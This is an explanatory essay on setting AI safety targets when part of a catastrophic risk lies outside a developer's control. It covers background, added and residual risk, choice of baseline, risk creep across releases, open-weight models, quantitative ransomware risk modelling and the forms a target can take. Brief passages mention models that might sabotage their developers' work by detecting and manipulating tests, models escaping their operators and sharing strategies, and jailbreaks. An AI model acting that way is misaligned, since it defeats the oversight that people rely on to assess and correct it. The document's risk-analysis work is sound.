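# Setting AI safety targets when part of the risk is outside the developer's control

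## What background risk is and why it complicates safety targets

A safety target binds a named actor to a stated limit on a specific risk over a set period. Regulators have long set such limits for nuclear plants, aircraft and ships, but targets for artificial intelligence are newer. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in South Korea to set thresholds above which they would treat severe risks from their models as intolerable. Such a target is fairly easy to state when all of the risk comes from the company it binds, but harder when part of the risk comes from somewhere else.

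Suppose an AI developer's licence requires the probability of a particular catastrophe, such as a man-made epidemic that kills millions, to stay below 1% a year. Suppose also that sources outside the developer's control (state weapons laboratories, terrorists who work without AI, rival companies' models) already contribute 2% a year. This 2% is the background risk. Even if the developer shuts down altogether, the probability will not fall below 2%, so nothing it does to its own products can meet the target. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever the background risk is higher than the target.

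The usual procedure for managing risk fails when the background risk alone exceeds the limit. Koessler and her co-authors explain that in other industries, a company estimates the risk of an activity, compares the estimate with a limit fixed beforehand, adds safety measures if the estimate is too high, and re-estimates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) similarly describes mitigation as reducing risk until it becomes acceptable. Both descriptions assume that whoever adds the measures can eventually get under the limit. If the background risk is 2% and the limit is 1%, the developer can keep adding measures and re-estimating without ever getting there.

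### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

"Frontier AI" means general-purpose models and systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones, so the frontier moves as models improve. Frontier developers are the companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Regulators' main concerns are cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of human control over the systems.

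These companies make most of their promises about such dangers in their safety frameworks, documents that set out which catastrophic risks a developer watches for, how it tests its models for them and which safeguards it will apply. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but legislators have since built on them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that drew on them.

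Few frameworks put a number on acceptable risk. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For such models, Anthropic promises to filter what the model will answer, control who may bypass the filters, and protect the model against theft. More recently, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its model Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. Astra was therefore the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level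 for cybersecurity, which committed the company to stronger safeguards.

Developers use capability as a proxy for risk because they can measure it. Koessler and colleagues regard estimates of AI risk as still highly unreliable, but tests of what a model can do as at least workable. The computing power used in training is even easier to measure, but they consider it a very imperfect proxy, useful only for picking out models that deserve a closer look. They advise developers to decide first how much risk is acceptable, then trace the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and set the capability threshold where the risk along those paths would exceed the limit. This calculation requires an assumption about background risk, because how much danger an ability creates depends on what an attacker could do without the model. A developer that sets a threshold has made such an assumption, even if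 it hasn't written it down. Anthropic states its assumption for its threshold on novel weapons, where it suggests comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

A developer's control over a model also depends on how it releases the model. With a closed model, users send requests to the company's servers, where the company can filter them, watch for abuse and cut off access. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights, the numerical parameters produced by training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies. Once released, a dangerous open-weight model becomes part of the background risk for every other developer.

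### The quantities and two formulas

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues adopt a similar definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety guide, rather than a broader one in general management standards that counts opportunities as well as harms. If the regulator names a single catastrophe and a single period, severity is fixed and only the probability can vary. The table uses the background risk of 2% a year from the example above and a hypothetical contribution of 0.5% from the developer's own system.

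| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background risk (*b*) | Probability that the harm arises from sources the regulated developer cannot reduce | 2% |
| Own risk (*d*) | Probability that the harm arises through the developer's own system with its safeguards in place | 0.5% |
| Total risk | Probability of the harm from all sources together | 2.49% |
| Added risk, or marginal risk | Total risk with the developer's system minus total risk without it | 0.49% |
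| Residual risk | The risk left after the developer has applied its safeguards; the same quantity as *d* | 0.5% |

The total comes from a short calculation. Assume that the sources are independent, meaning that whether one of them causes the catastrophe has no bearing on whether the other does. The chance that the background sources cause nothing is 1 − *b*, the chance that the developer's system causes nothing is 1 − *d*, and the chance of a year with no catastrophe is the product of the two. So:

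total risk = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*) = *b* + *d* − *bd*

The last term prevents double counting of years in which both sources would have caused the harm. In the example it is 0.02 × 0.005, or 0.01%, which is why the total is 2.49% and not 2.5%. Without the developer's system the total would simply be *b*. Subtracting that leaves:

added risk = *d* − *bd* = *d*(1 − *b*)

Rearranging the first formula gives the most risk a developer can add and still meet a target. If the limit on total risk is *T*, then *d* can be at most (*T* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). With a limit of 1% and a background risk of 0.6%, the developer may contribute about 0.4%. With a background risk of 2%, the permitted contribution is negative, which no real system can achieve.

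Under the second formula, added risk falls as the background rises, even if the developer changes nothing. At a background of 2%, a system with an own risk of 0.5% has an added risk of 0.49%, so confusing the two makes little difference. At a background of 50%, the same system adds only 0.25%. A developer in a very dangerous world can therefore report a smaller added risk than an identical developer in a safe one.

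### When the sources are not independent

Both formulas assume that the risks are independent, but there is often reason to doubt this in cases of deliberate misuse. Suppose a terrorist group relies on an open-weight model and has a 2% chance of success each year. A second developer then releases an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards, and the group switches to it. The second model's own risk is now 2%, but total risk is still 2% and the added risk is zero, because the models are substitutes and there is still one group making one attempt. The formula would put total risk at 3.96%.

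Models can also be more dangerous in combination. Two models may each lack something an attacker needs, so testing either one alone finds almost no risk, but an attacker who uses both can complete the attack. The formula then gives a total near zero when the true risk could be large.

According to Williams and colleagues, a dangerous model adds no risk beyond that of an existing one only if three conditions hold. Attackers must know that the existing model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing more by using both models together. Williams and colleagues think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely to hold. For instance, an attacker may know only the most famous model, or may lack the hardware and skill to run an open-weight one. This judgement rests on reasoning rather than measurement, but it is enough to show that a developer can't assume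 attackers would use a comparable model instead just because one exists.

A model that gives bad medical advice endangers each person who consults it, so a second such model adds to the harm to the extent that it reaches more people. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues note that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping its operators, two such models could double the probability of an escape. If the two risks are independent, the total is 1.99%. They add that escaped models might exchange code and strategies, in which case even the doubled figure would be too low.

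Added risk is still well defined, because it is the difference between two total risks, but the shortcut *d*(1 − *b*) no longer gives its value. Someone has to estimate the total risk both with the system and without it, and one of those cases is hypothetical.

### Three things that developers cannot control

People who call a risk "uncontrollable" may have any of three things in mind.

Some hazards exist without AI, such as weapons programmes and criminal hacking that rely on human expertise alone, and natural epidemics. These are background risk for any AI developer.

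For any one company, other developers' models are also a source of background risk. OpenAI's framework, which Williams and colleagues quote, allows for the case in which a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI writes that such a release could raise the "baseline risk of severe harm" and limit how far its own safeguards can reduce risk. Anthropic similarly refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

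The developer's own system also carries some risk that no known safeguard removes. Users find jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or disguising a request so that the model ignores its restrictions. Developers patch them but can never be sure they have found them all. Anthropic expects its protections against biological and chemical misuse to keep meeting its standard but says it cannot offer guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers". It also says it cannot offer guarantees about models that might sabotage their developer's work, because such models may become able to detect and manipulate the tests.

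This last kind is residual risk and belongs in *d*, not in background risk, even if the developer has done all it can while still running the system. The developer could also restrict the system to fewer users, delay it until better safeguards exist, or not build it. Had it never built the system, the jailbreaks would not exist, though natural epidemics and rival models would remain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argues that the size of the risk from AI development depends on choices and is not fixed like the odds of a dice throw, even though nobody can reduce it to exactly zero.

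How risk is classified affects how much of it the developer must answer for. Suppose a system has an own risk of 3%, and known safeguards could remove only 0.5 percentage points of it. If the remaining 2.5 points counted as background risk, the developer would answer for only 0.5 points. The less anyone knew about making a type of system safe, the less risk its developer would have to answer for. For systems it classes as high-risk, the EU AI Act instead requires an overall residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", as quoted by Koessler and colleagues.

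Human attackers are always outside the developer's control, so whether their risk counts as background depends on the route they take. An attacker who works from textbooks or a rival's model is part of the background, while one who uses the developer's product or steals its weights adds to the developer's own risk. Anthropic treats theft this way, asking developers to argue that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe through the product or through stolen weights. An open-weight release is harder to classify, since the developer can no longer withdraw the model. But the developer could have chosen not to publish it, so it seems right to count that risk as the developer's own and as background for every other developer.

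### What a government can reach

Whether a risk counts as background depends on whose control is being considered. Suppose ten developers each run a system that has a 1% chance per year of causing a particular harm, the risks are independent, and nothing else can cause the harm. The total risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6% a year. Each developer faces a background risk of roughly 8.6% from the other nine, so none of them could meet a 1% target for total risk alone. A government with authority over all ten could bring the total to just under 1% by requiring each developer to cut its own risk to 0.1%.

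Anthropic argues that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on many developers. It gives this as a reason for separating, since February 2026, what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says those recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all relevant developers, and Amodei has since proposed legislation to that end. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the plan would let regulators block commercial releases, as well as internal training and deployment, if they found the risk unacceptable. Anthropic has an obvious interest in rules that bind its competitors, but overall risk depends on many developers regardless.

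Governments can also reduce some hazards unrelated to AI, by monitoring for new diseases or stockpiling vaccines. But a national regulator cannot license a foreign developer that stays out of its market, or recall weights already on thousands of private machines. Still, a state can sensibly aim to limit total risk to 1% even though a company may have no way to meet that limit, so a target has to specify who must meet it.

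### Two meanings of "absolute risk"

Much of the writing on this subject contrasts marginal risk with "absolute risk", a term with no settled meaning. Williams and colleagues use it for the total amount of risk. In its policy, Anthropic promises to analyse the "remaining absolute risk" of each threat, which it explains as the risk left after its own mitigations. This is residual risk. A few paragraphs later, it also refers to the absolute level of risk that AI systems such as its own impose across the industry. That is wider than one company's residual risk but narrower than total risk, because it excludes hazards that exist without AI.

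These usages can give very different figures. In the example with a background of 2% and an own risk of 0.5%, suppose that 1.5 percentage points of the background come from other developers' models. Absolute risk is then 2.49% in Williams and colleagues' sense, 0.5% in Anthropic's sense of leftover risk, and about 2% in the industry-wide sense. If a rule capped "absolute risk" at 1% without defining the term, this developer could not comply under the first definition but would already comply under the second.

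## Deciding what counts as background and measuring it

Added risk is the total risk with the new model minus the total risk in a baseline world without it, so it depends on which baseline the developer chooses. The developer could compare its new model with people who have no AI, the technology of some earlier year, the world when it released its previous model, or the best models attackers can get today.

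The choice of background can change the answer tenfold. In the table below, the 2% background from the earlier example is the total risk in 2023. Other models have since raised the total to 2.9%, and the new release would bring it to 3%. All the figures are invented.

| Baseline | Total risk in that world | Added risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 1.9% | 1.1 points |
| Technology of 2023 | 2.0% | 1.0 point |
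| World at the developer's previous release | 2.7% | 0.3 points |
| Best models available today | 2.9% | 0.1 points |

The public faces the same danger in every row. A comparison with people who have no AI shows how much all AI has changed that danger. Using an earlier year gives a similar answer, except that attackers keep the weaker AI of that time. The developer's own previous model is the easiest baseline to use, because the developer can run the same tests on both models. But the 0.3 points in the table include the effect of whatever rivals released in between, and a company that releases a model every few months will usually find that the latest change was small. The best models available today are the right baseline for asking what would change if the developer held back this one release.

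### Baselines before and after modern AI

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga narrow the choice of baseline to two options. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies don't consistently specify which baseline applies. They want developers to specify the baseline because, under a post-AI one, each model can look safe while the combined risk from all of them becomes unacceptable. They also ask developers to be more open about what drives the risk, and to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it gets too high.

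There is a good case for reporting both figures. The 1.0 point in the table is the rise in risk since 2023, and the 0.1 point is the part of that rise this release would cause. If a developer reports only the smaller figure as its "marginal risk", the report is accurate, but readers can't tell that total risk has gone up by half.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) illustrates how much developers' baselines vary. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. As of June 2025, Microsoft compared its models with the tools and information currently available, including open-weight models. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes, meaning harms that nobody could already cause with existing resources, including other frontier models. Both baselines move whenever anyone releases a better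 model. Amazon asked whether a model gave material help beyond public research or "existing tools", but it is unclear whether those tools include rival AI models. Anthropic used a fixed baseline of 2023 when it assessed a model's risk before safeguards.

### How small steps add up

Moving baselines have a weakness that the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Each model adds only a little to the existing risk and stays under its own limit, but these additions accumulate.

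Suppose a regulator allows each release to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the latest total. Ten releases, from one developer or several, then each add exactly 0.1.

| Release | Total risk afterwards | Added over the latest baseline | Added over 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Second | 2.2% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| Fifth | 2.5% | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
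| Sixth | 2.6% | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |
| Tenth | 3.0% | 0.1 points | 1.0 point |

Every release passes, and total risk rises from 2% to 3%. Had the regulator applied the same 0.1-point limit to the increase since 2023, the second release would have failed. That may be stricter than anyone intends, since it leaves room for only one step. With a limit of 0.5 points over 2023, the sixth release would have failed and the total would have stopped at 2.5%. In general, release number *n* adds *n* × 0.1 points over the starting year, so the first to fail is the first for which that product exceeds the limit. (If the limit were a proportion of current risk, the steps would grow as well.)

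Whether a fixed baseline detects the drift also depends on how assessors apply it. They could compare today's world, including the new model, with the world of 2023, or they could imagine adding only the new model to the world of 2023. The two methods give the same result if each of the ten models improves on the last and attackers always switch to the best one. In that case, the tenth model would add the full point to the world of 2023 by itself and fail.

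They disagree if the models are separate hazards. Suppose ten developers each run a system with a 0.1% chance a year of escaping their control and causing the catastrophe, and the risks are independent. Any one of these systems, added alone to the world of 2023, raises the risk by 0.1% × (1 − 0.02), or 0.098 percentage points, and passes. With all ten running, total risk is about 2.98%. Assessors who apply a fixed baseline to one model at a time can therefore detect growth in what models can do but miss growth in the number of models.

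Comparing whole worlds catches both, but it raises a fairness problem. Under the 0.5-point limit, the developer of the sixth model can't release it, although it adds no more than the first one did, because the first five releases have used up the allowance. A moving baseline has a different flaw, which is that one irresponsible developer can shift it for everyone, as the Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges. If that developer's release adds 0.8 points, a comparable model from the next company may add almost nothing, and some developers' policies treat a competitor's release of this kind as grounds for relaxing their own safeguards.

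### When the reference year is long past

The main objection to a fixed baseline is that it goes out of date. The Frontier Model Forum points out that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment raised the non-AI part of the risk from 2% to 3%. A comparison with 2023 would then show an increase of one percentage point before anyone had released a new model, and even a harmless model would fail. If better disease surveillance had instead cut the non-AI risk to 1%, developers could together add one percentage point of risk and the comparison would show no increase.

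Assessors can hold only AI fixed, so that the baseline is today's world with the AI models of 2023. Developers are then not blamed for risk added by cheaper equipment or credited with risk reduced by better surveillance. But nobody can observe that world, so someone has to estimate what it would be like, which takes more guesswork each year.

The Forum also argues that a fixed baseline could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors take fewer precautions, and that no company could keep to one indefinitely without industry-wide standards. The Forum represents the companies that a fixed baseline would restrain, but its argument has some merit. A developer refused permission for the tenth model could correctly reply that the public still faces a risk of 2.9%. But the developers of the other nine could have said much the same, and if a regulator accepts the reply every time, total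 risk reaches 3%. It seems sensible to use the fixed baseline to judge whether the industry as a whole has created too much risk, and the moving one to estimate how much a single refusal would reduce risk.

A current example is the 2023 comparison for novel weapons mentioned earlier, which Anthropic suggests in a footnote to its current policy, version 3.4. Fixing the year helps because later models, from Anthropic or anyone else, can't change the baseline. But anyone who applies this comparison in late 2026 has to estimate what a capable team could do with three-year-old models, when scientists have had much better ones for years. Suppose a chemist worked out a method with an AI model's help and published it in the open literature in 2025. The assessor has to decide whether the method belongs in the baseline. Including it makes some of what AI has contributed since 2023 part of the background,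 but excluding such work requires the assessor to go through the literature and guess which results people would have reached without AI.

### Comparing open-weight releases with the frontier

The choice of baseline matters more for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw a released model if the comparison turns out to be wrong. Tse, Galeev and colleagues propose a method in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, wrote with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They propose comparing each release with existing tools and proprietary models. They reason that a release adds very little risk if it only reproduces abilities that people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

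They scale the checks to how a release compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that matches them needs standard evaluations and shared safety guidance, and one that falls well below them needs only light checks. This concentrates effort on the releases where it matters most and spares small developers from rules meant for frontier models. Z.AI publishes models that would be tested this way, so it has an interest in a test that gives most of them only light checks.

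Comparing models by ability alone can mislead, because attackers cannot use all of a closed model's abilities. Suppose a closed model would add 1 point of risk if anyone could use it freely, but its developer's filters reduce that to 0.1. An open-weight model of equal ability could add close to the full point, because users can remove its safeguards. The two models would get the same score on an ability test, so a developer that looked only at the scores would conclude that the open release added no risk.

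Tse and colleagues say that developers should treat an open-weight model as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one, and should test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it by further training. They note that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. By that reasoning, matching the best closed models does not justify lighter checks on an open-weight model. It is more useful to compare the model with what attackers can get now, which is the best open-weight model without its safeguards and the best closed models with theirs.

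Under the same framework, developers should periodically review whether the cumulative trend has shifted the point at which they should hold a model back, because small increases can compound over successive releases even when each looks acceptable. The framework also suggests staged release as a middle course, with Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners first tested that model in controlled settings, and the company published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

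### Estimating risk step by step

The totals so far have been invented. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of finding real ones into two parts. The first is building scenarios that trace the steps from a source of danger to a harm, and the second is estimating how likely and severe each scenario is. The paper argues that a model's test scores are an input to this calculation and cannot replace its result.

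A related group at SaferAI, a research organisation, has turned this into a procedure. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, and keep a plausible and representative set.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps an attempt must get through and the damage if it succeeds.
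3. Estimate each quantity without AI, using historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and have an expert in the field review the result.
4. Pick indicators of AI ability, mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation, drawing values at random from each plausible range many times over to get a distribution of total risk.

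The third step produces the background and the fifth the change that AI makes. The arithmetic in between is simple:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

If an attempt has to get through several steps, its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. For a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, the group's central estimates for attackers without AI included 50% for running malicious code on the victim's machines, 70% for gaining administrator rights and 90% for collecting valuable files. An attack with only these three steps would succeed 31.5% of the time. If AI raised the first figure to 60% and changed nothing else, that would rise to 37.8%. If either of two independent routes is enough, the probability of success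 is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), the rule used earlier to combine background risk with own risk.

Loss of control fits this scheme less well. Nobody can lose control of an AI system in a world without AI, so there is no comparable baseline to estimate, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. Under a pre-AI baseline, all of this risk is added risk. Only a post-AI baseline includes background risk, which comes from other developers' systems.

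### A worked baseline for ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies through a flaw in internet-facing software. They both steal and encrypt the victim's data, which gives them two threats to bargain with.

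No register of such groups exists, so the researchers worked down from a larger number. They assumed there were about 700 affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. They assumed that roughly 200 of these were groups of the right size and skill, and that 40% of those groups attack companies of the right size, which leaves 80. About 40% of ransomware attacks use a second form of extortion, which reduces the number to 32. About 29% of break-ins start from a software flaw, which leaves about ten groups. Lower and higher shares at each stage give a range of 1 to 40.

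They estimated attempts per group in two rough ways. A ten-person team could probably manage about 150 attacks a year, while working back from historical attack data gave about 350. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. Multiplying the central estimates for the number of groups and attempts per group gives 2,000 attempts a year worldwide. Multiplying the two low ends gives 75, and the two high ends 20,000. Those extremes are unlikely to occur together, but they show roughly how loosely the data constrain the background, even for a common crime. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

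The method relies on expert reviewers to catch mistakes in such estimates, so Murray and colleagues tested whether one would. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. They changed the probability of running malicious code from 50% to 85%, of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, and of collecting files from 90% to 25%. The expert objected to all three. For running malicious code, he suggested about 60%, closer to the original value than to the false one.

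This evidence is encouraging but limited. The experiment involved one reviewer, the researchers had warned him that the scenario might contain false values, and the planted errors were large, at 20 to 65 percentage points. It suggests that a forewarned expert can spot a badly wrong number, but it cannot show that the original numbers were right. The researchers had marked the source material for all three as weak.

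### Estimating the change that AI makes

To estimate the change due to AI, the cyber researchers used two benchmarks, one made up of hacking-competition exercises and the other of real software vulnerabilities. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the ransomware scenario alone, each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. Because this took so long, the researchers had a language model play five different experts for the other eight scenarios, and one human expert looked over its answers for implausible values.

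With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and lower in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower estimates. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which may be true. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had used, which lowered the average even where their central estimate had hardly changed. Part of the apparent fall in risk therefore comes from estimating the baseline and the risk with AI in different ways. A developer that measured background risk by one method and its own model's effect by another could make the same mistake and report a reduction in risk that isn't there.

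The estimates also depended on who made them. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probabilities were close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. That advice would hold even if the two groups had agreed, because the figures predate a year of progress, including the OpenAI model Astra described earlier.

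These figures compare a pre-AI baseline, in which attackers get no real benefit from AI, with a world in which all attackers have full use of it and there are no effective safeguards. The difference measures the risk added by AI as a whole, so even precise figures would not show how much one company's model adds. To estimate what a single release adds to the risk from existing models, a developer could run the same calculation twice, once with the test scores of the best model attackers can already use and once with those of the new model, and then allow for the safeguards on each.

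The records behind a pre-AI baseline are also going out of date. The researchers say that most of their statistics cover the last two or three years, before attackers used AI widely. But they report that OpenAI's GPT-4o could already solve 12.5% of the competition exercises in May 2024, so attackers may have used AI in some of the recent attacks in the data. Statistics from later years will include more AI-assisted attacks. Anyone who wants a baseline without AI will have to rely on old records or run experiments in which participants work without it.

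### What a control group can measure

A randomised trial can create that condition. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI models and give both groups the same tasks. The performance of the group without models shows what people can do anyway, which is one part of background risk. The difference between the groups' performance measures uplift, the extra ability that the models provide.

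Hong and colleagues published a trial of this kind in February 2026. They had 153 people attempt practical laboratory work, some with AI models available in mid-2025 and the rest with only the internet. Among those with models, 5.2% succeeded, slightly less than the 6.6% of those without.

The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. The percentages correspond to four successes among 77 people with models and five among 76 with internet only, so one more success in the group with models would have erased most of the gap. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet-only group to about 6 points in favour of the group with models. The trial is therefore compatible both with no effect and with models nearly doubling the success rate. The background rate is also uncertain, because five successes among 76 people are consistent with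 a true rate from about 3% to 15%.

The 6.6% should stay useful for longer than the 5.2%, because it depends on what people can learn without a model. Murray and colleagues regard uplift studies as among the most comprehensive evidence available, but warn that they apply to particular models and soon become obsolete. The models behind the 5.2% are already more than a year old. But search engines now put AI-written answers among their results, so later researchers will have to work harder to keep a control group free of AI.

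The choice of control group also determines the baseline. A control group with access to the internet alone approximates a pre-AI world. For a post-AI baseline, researchers would give the control group the best model already on the market and the other group the new one. To turn the laboratory success rate from either design into a yearly probability of catastrophe, an assessor would have to put it into a calculation like SaferAI's, alongside estimates of how many people would try, how often, and whether they could manage the remaining steps.

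### The background from nature

The most extreme harms have no past events to count, but their absence is evidence about how often they occur. Murray and colleagues observe, for example, that the lack of biological weapons attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on how frequent such attacks can be. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall applied the same reasoning to human extinction in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019).

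Their argument starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction from natural causes is *m* each year, the chance of surviving that long is (1 − *m*)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. With *m* at 1 in 14,000, that is less than one in a million, so a rate this high is almost impossible to reconcile with our survival. With *m* at 1 in 87,000, the chance of survival is about 10%, so the true rate is probably lower than that as well. The bound covers all natural hazards combined, including asteroids, volcanic eruptions, natural diseases and any that nobody has yet identified. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors also considered that the past could look safer than it was because only survivors can do the calculation, and concluded that this was unlikely to change their bounds much.

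For a safety target that concerns extinction, the natural background risk of less than about 0.001% a year is small enough to ignore beside most of the figures discussed for AI. That number does not apply to lesser catastrophes. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people without bringing humanity close to extinction, so the natural background risk of an epidemic that kills millions must be far higher.

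The bound also doesn't limit the risk from anything people have made. Almost all of those 200,000 years passed without nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI, so human survival over that period is no evidence of how dangerous these are. The record since 1945 is too short to give a similarly low bound. By the standard that gives 1 in 87,000 for natural causes, 81 years of survival rules out only a yearly risk of extinction from nuclear weapons above about 2.8%, and three years of survival since 2023 rules out only a yearly risk from AI above about 54%.

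## Choosing which risk the target limits

Even with an agreed estimate of the background risk, a regulator still has to decide what the target should limit. It could limit the danger from all sources, limit one developer's part in that danger, or set no limit and simply require good safeguards. There are five main forms:

1. A total cap keeps the probability of the harm from all sources together at or below a limit, *T*.
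2. An added-risk cap keeps the increase due to the developer's system at or below a limit, *a*.
3. An own-risk cap keeps the risk left in the developer's own system, after safeguards, at or below a limit, *r*.
4. A proportional cap keeps the increase at or below a fixed fraction, *k*, of the background risk.
5. A best-safeguards duty has no number. The developer must use the best safeguards available, and may then run the system whatever risk remains.

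Developers' frameworks rarely give numbers, but their wording often implies one of these forms. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, which Anterola, Ball and colleagues quote in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), covers models that help attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. That is an added-risk cap without the number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another framework, which reserves its critical level for models that would "uniquely enable" one of the developer's attack scenarios. This is also a test of added risk, but a lenient one, because a model could make an existing route to catastrophe much easier without being the only way to follow it. (The same framework's lower levels do depend on how much a model helps.)

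A numerical target can still be unclear about whose risk it limits. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If this covers all language models together, it limits the total risk from the industry. If ten developers each apply it to their own model, and the risks are independent, the yearly chance that at least one model enables such damage could reach 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The paper defines risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society accepts from AI systems, which favours the industry-wide reading, but under its framework each developer sets its own tolerance.

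### The own risk that each form permits

If the sources are independent, a total cap of *T* limits the developer's own risk, *d*, to (*T* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), as shown earlier. Added risk is *d*(1 − *b*), so an added-risk cap of *a* limits *d* to *a*/(1 − *b*). The proportional cap limits added risk to *kb*, and therefore *d* to *kb*/(1 − *b*). The own-risk cap limits *d* directly.

The table applies these formulas with *T* at 1%, *a* and *r* at 0.1%, and *k* at 10%. Each cell shows the limit on the developer's own risk, followed by the total risk if the developer reaches that limit.

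| Form | Permitted own risk | *b* = 0.2% | *b* = 0.95% | *b* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cap | (*T* − *b*)/(1 − *b*) | 0.80%; total 1.00% | 0.05%; total 1.00% | none; total 2.00% |
| Added-risk cap | *a*/(1 − *b*) | 0.10%; total 0.30% | 0.10%; total 1.05% | 0.10%; total 2.10% |
| Own-risk cap | *r* | 0.10%; total 0.30% | 0.10%; total 1.05% | 0.10%; total 2.10% |
| Proportional cap | *kb*/(1 − *b*) | 0.02%; total 0.22% | 0.10%; total 1.05% | 0.20%; total 2.20% |
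| Best-safeguards duty | no formula | depends on safeguards | depends on safeguards | depends on safeguards |

The total cap is the loosest of the four numerical forms when the background is low and the strictest when it is high. At a background of 0.2%, it permits eight times as much own risk as the own-risk cap, and at 2% it permits none. It becomes stricter than the added-risk cap once the background passes *T* − *a*, which is 0.9% here. The proportional cap loosens as the background rises, and becomes looser than the added-risk cap once the background passes *a*/*k*, or 1%. At a background of 0.95%, three of the four caps permit about 0.10%, so a regulator that tested its rule only at that level would see little difference between those three.

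The added-risk and own-risk caps look interchangeable in the table only because the calculation assumes independence. In the earlier example, a terrorist group has a 2% chance of success with either of two equally capable open-weight models. Each model adds no risk while the other is available, so both pass an added-risk cap of 0.1%, even though the 2% risk would disappear if neither existed. If the group is equally likely to use either one, each model has an own risk of 1%, so both fail an own-risk cap of 0.1%.

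### Who gains from misstating the background

Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates of their own risk. If the target also refers to background risk, companies have a second estimate they could distort, and the form of the target determines whether they would want that estimate to be too high or too low.

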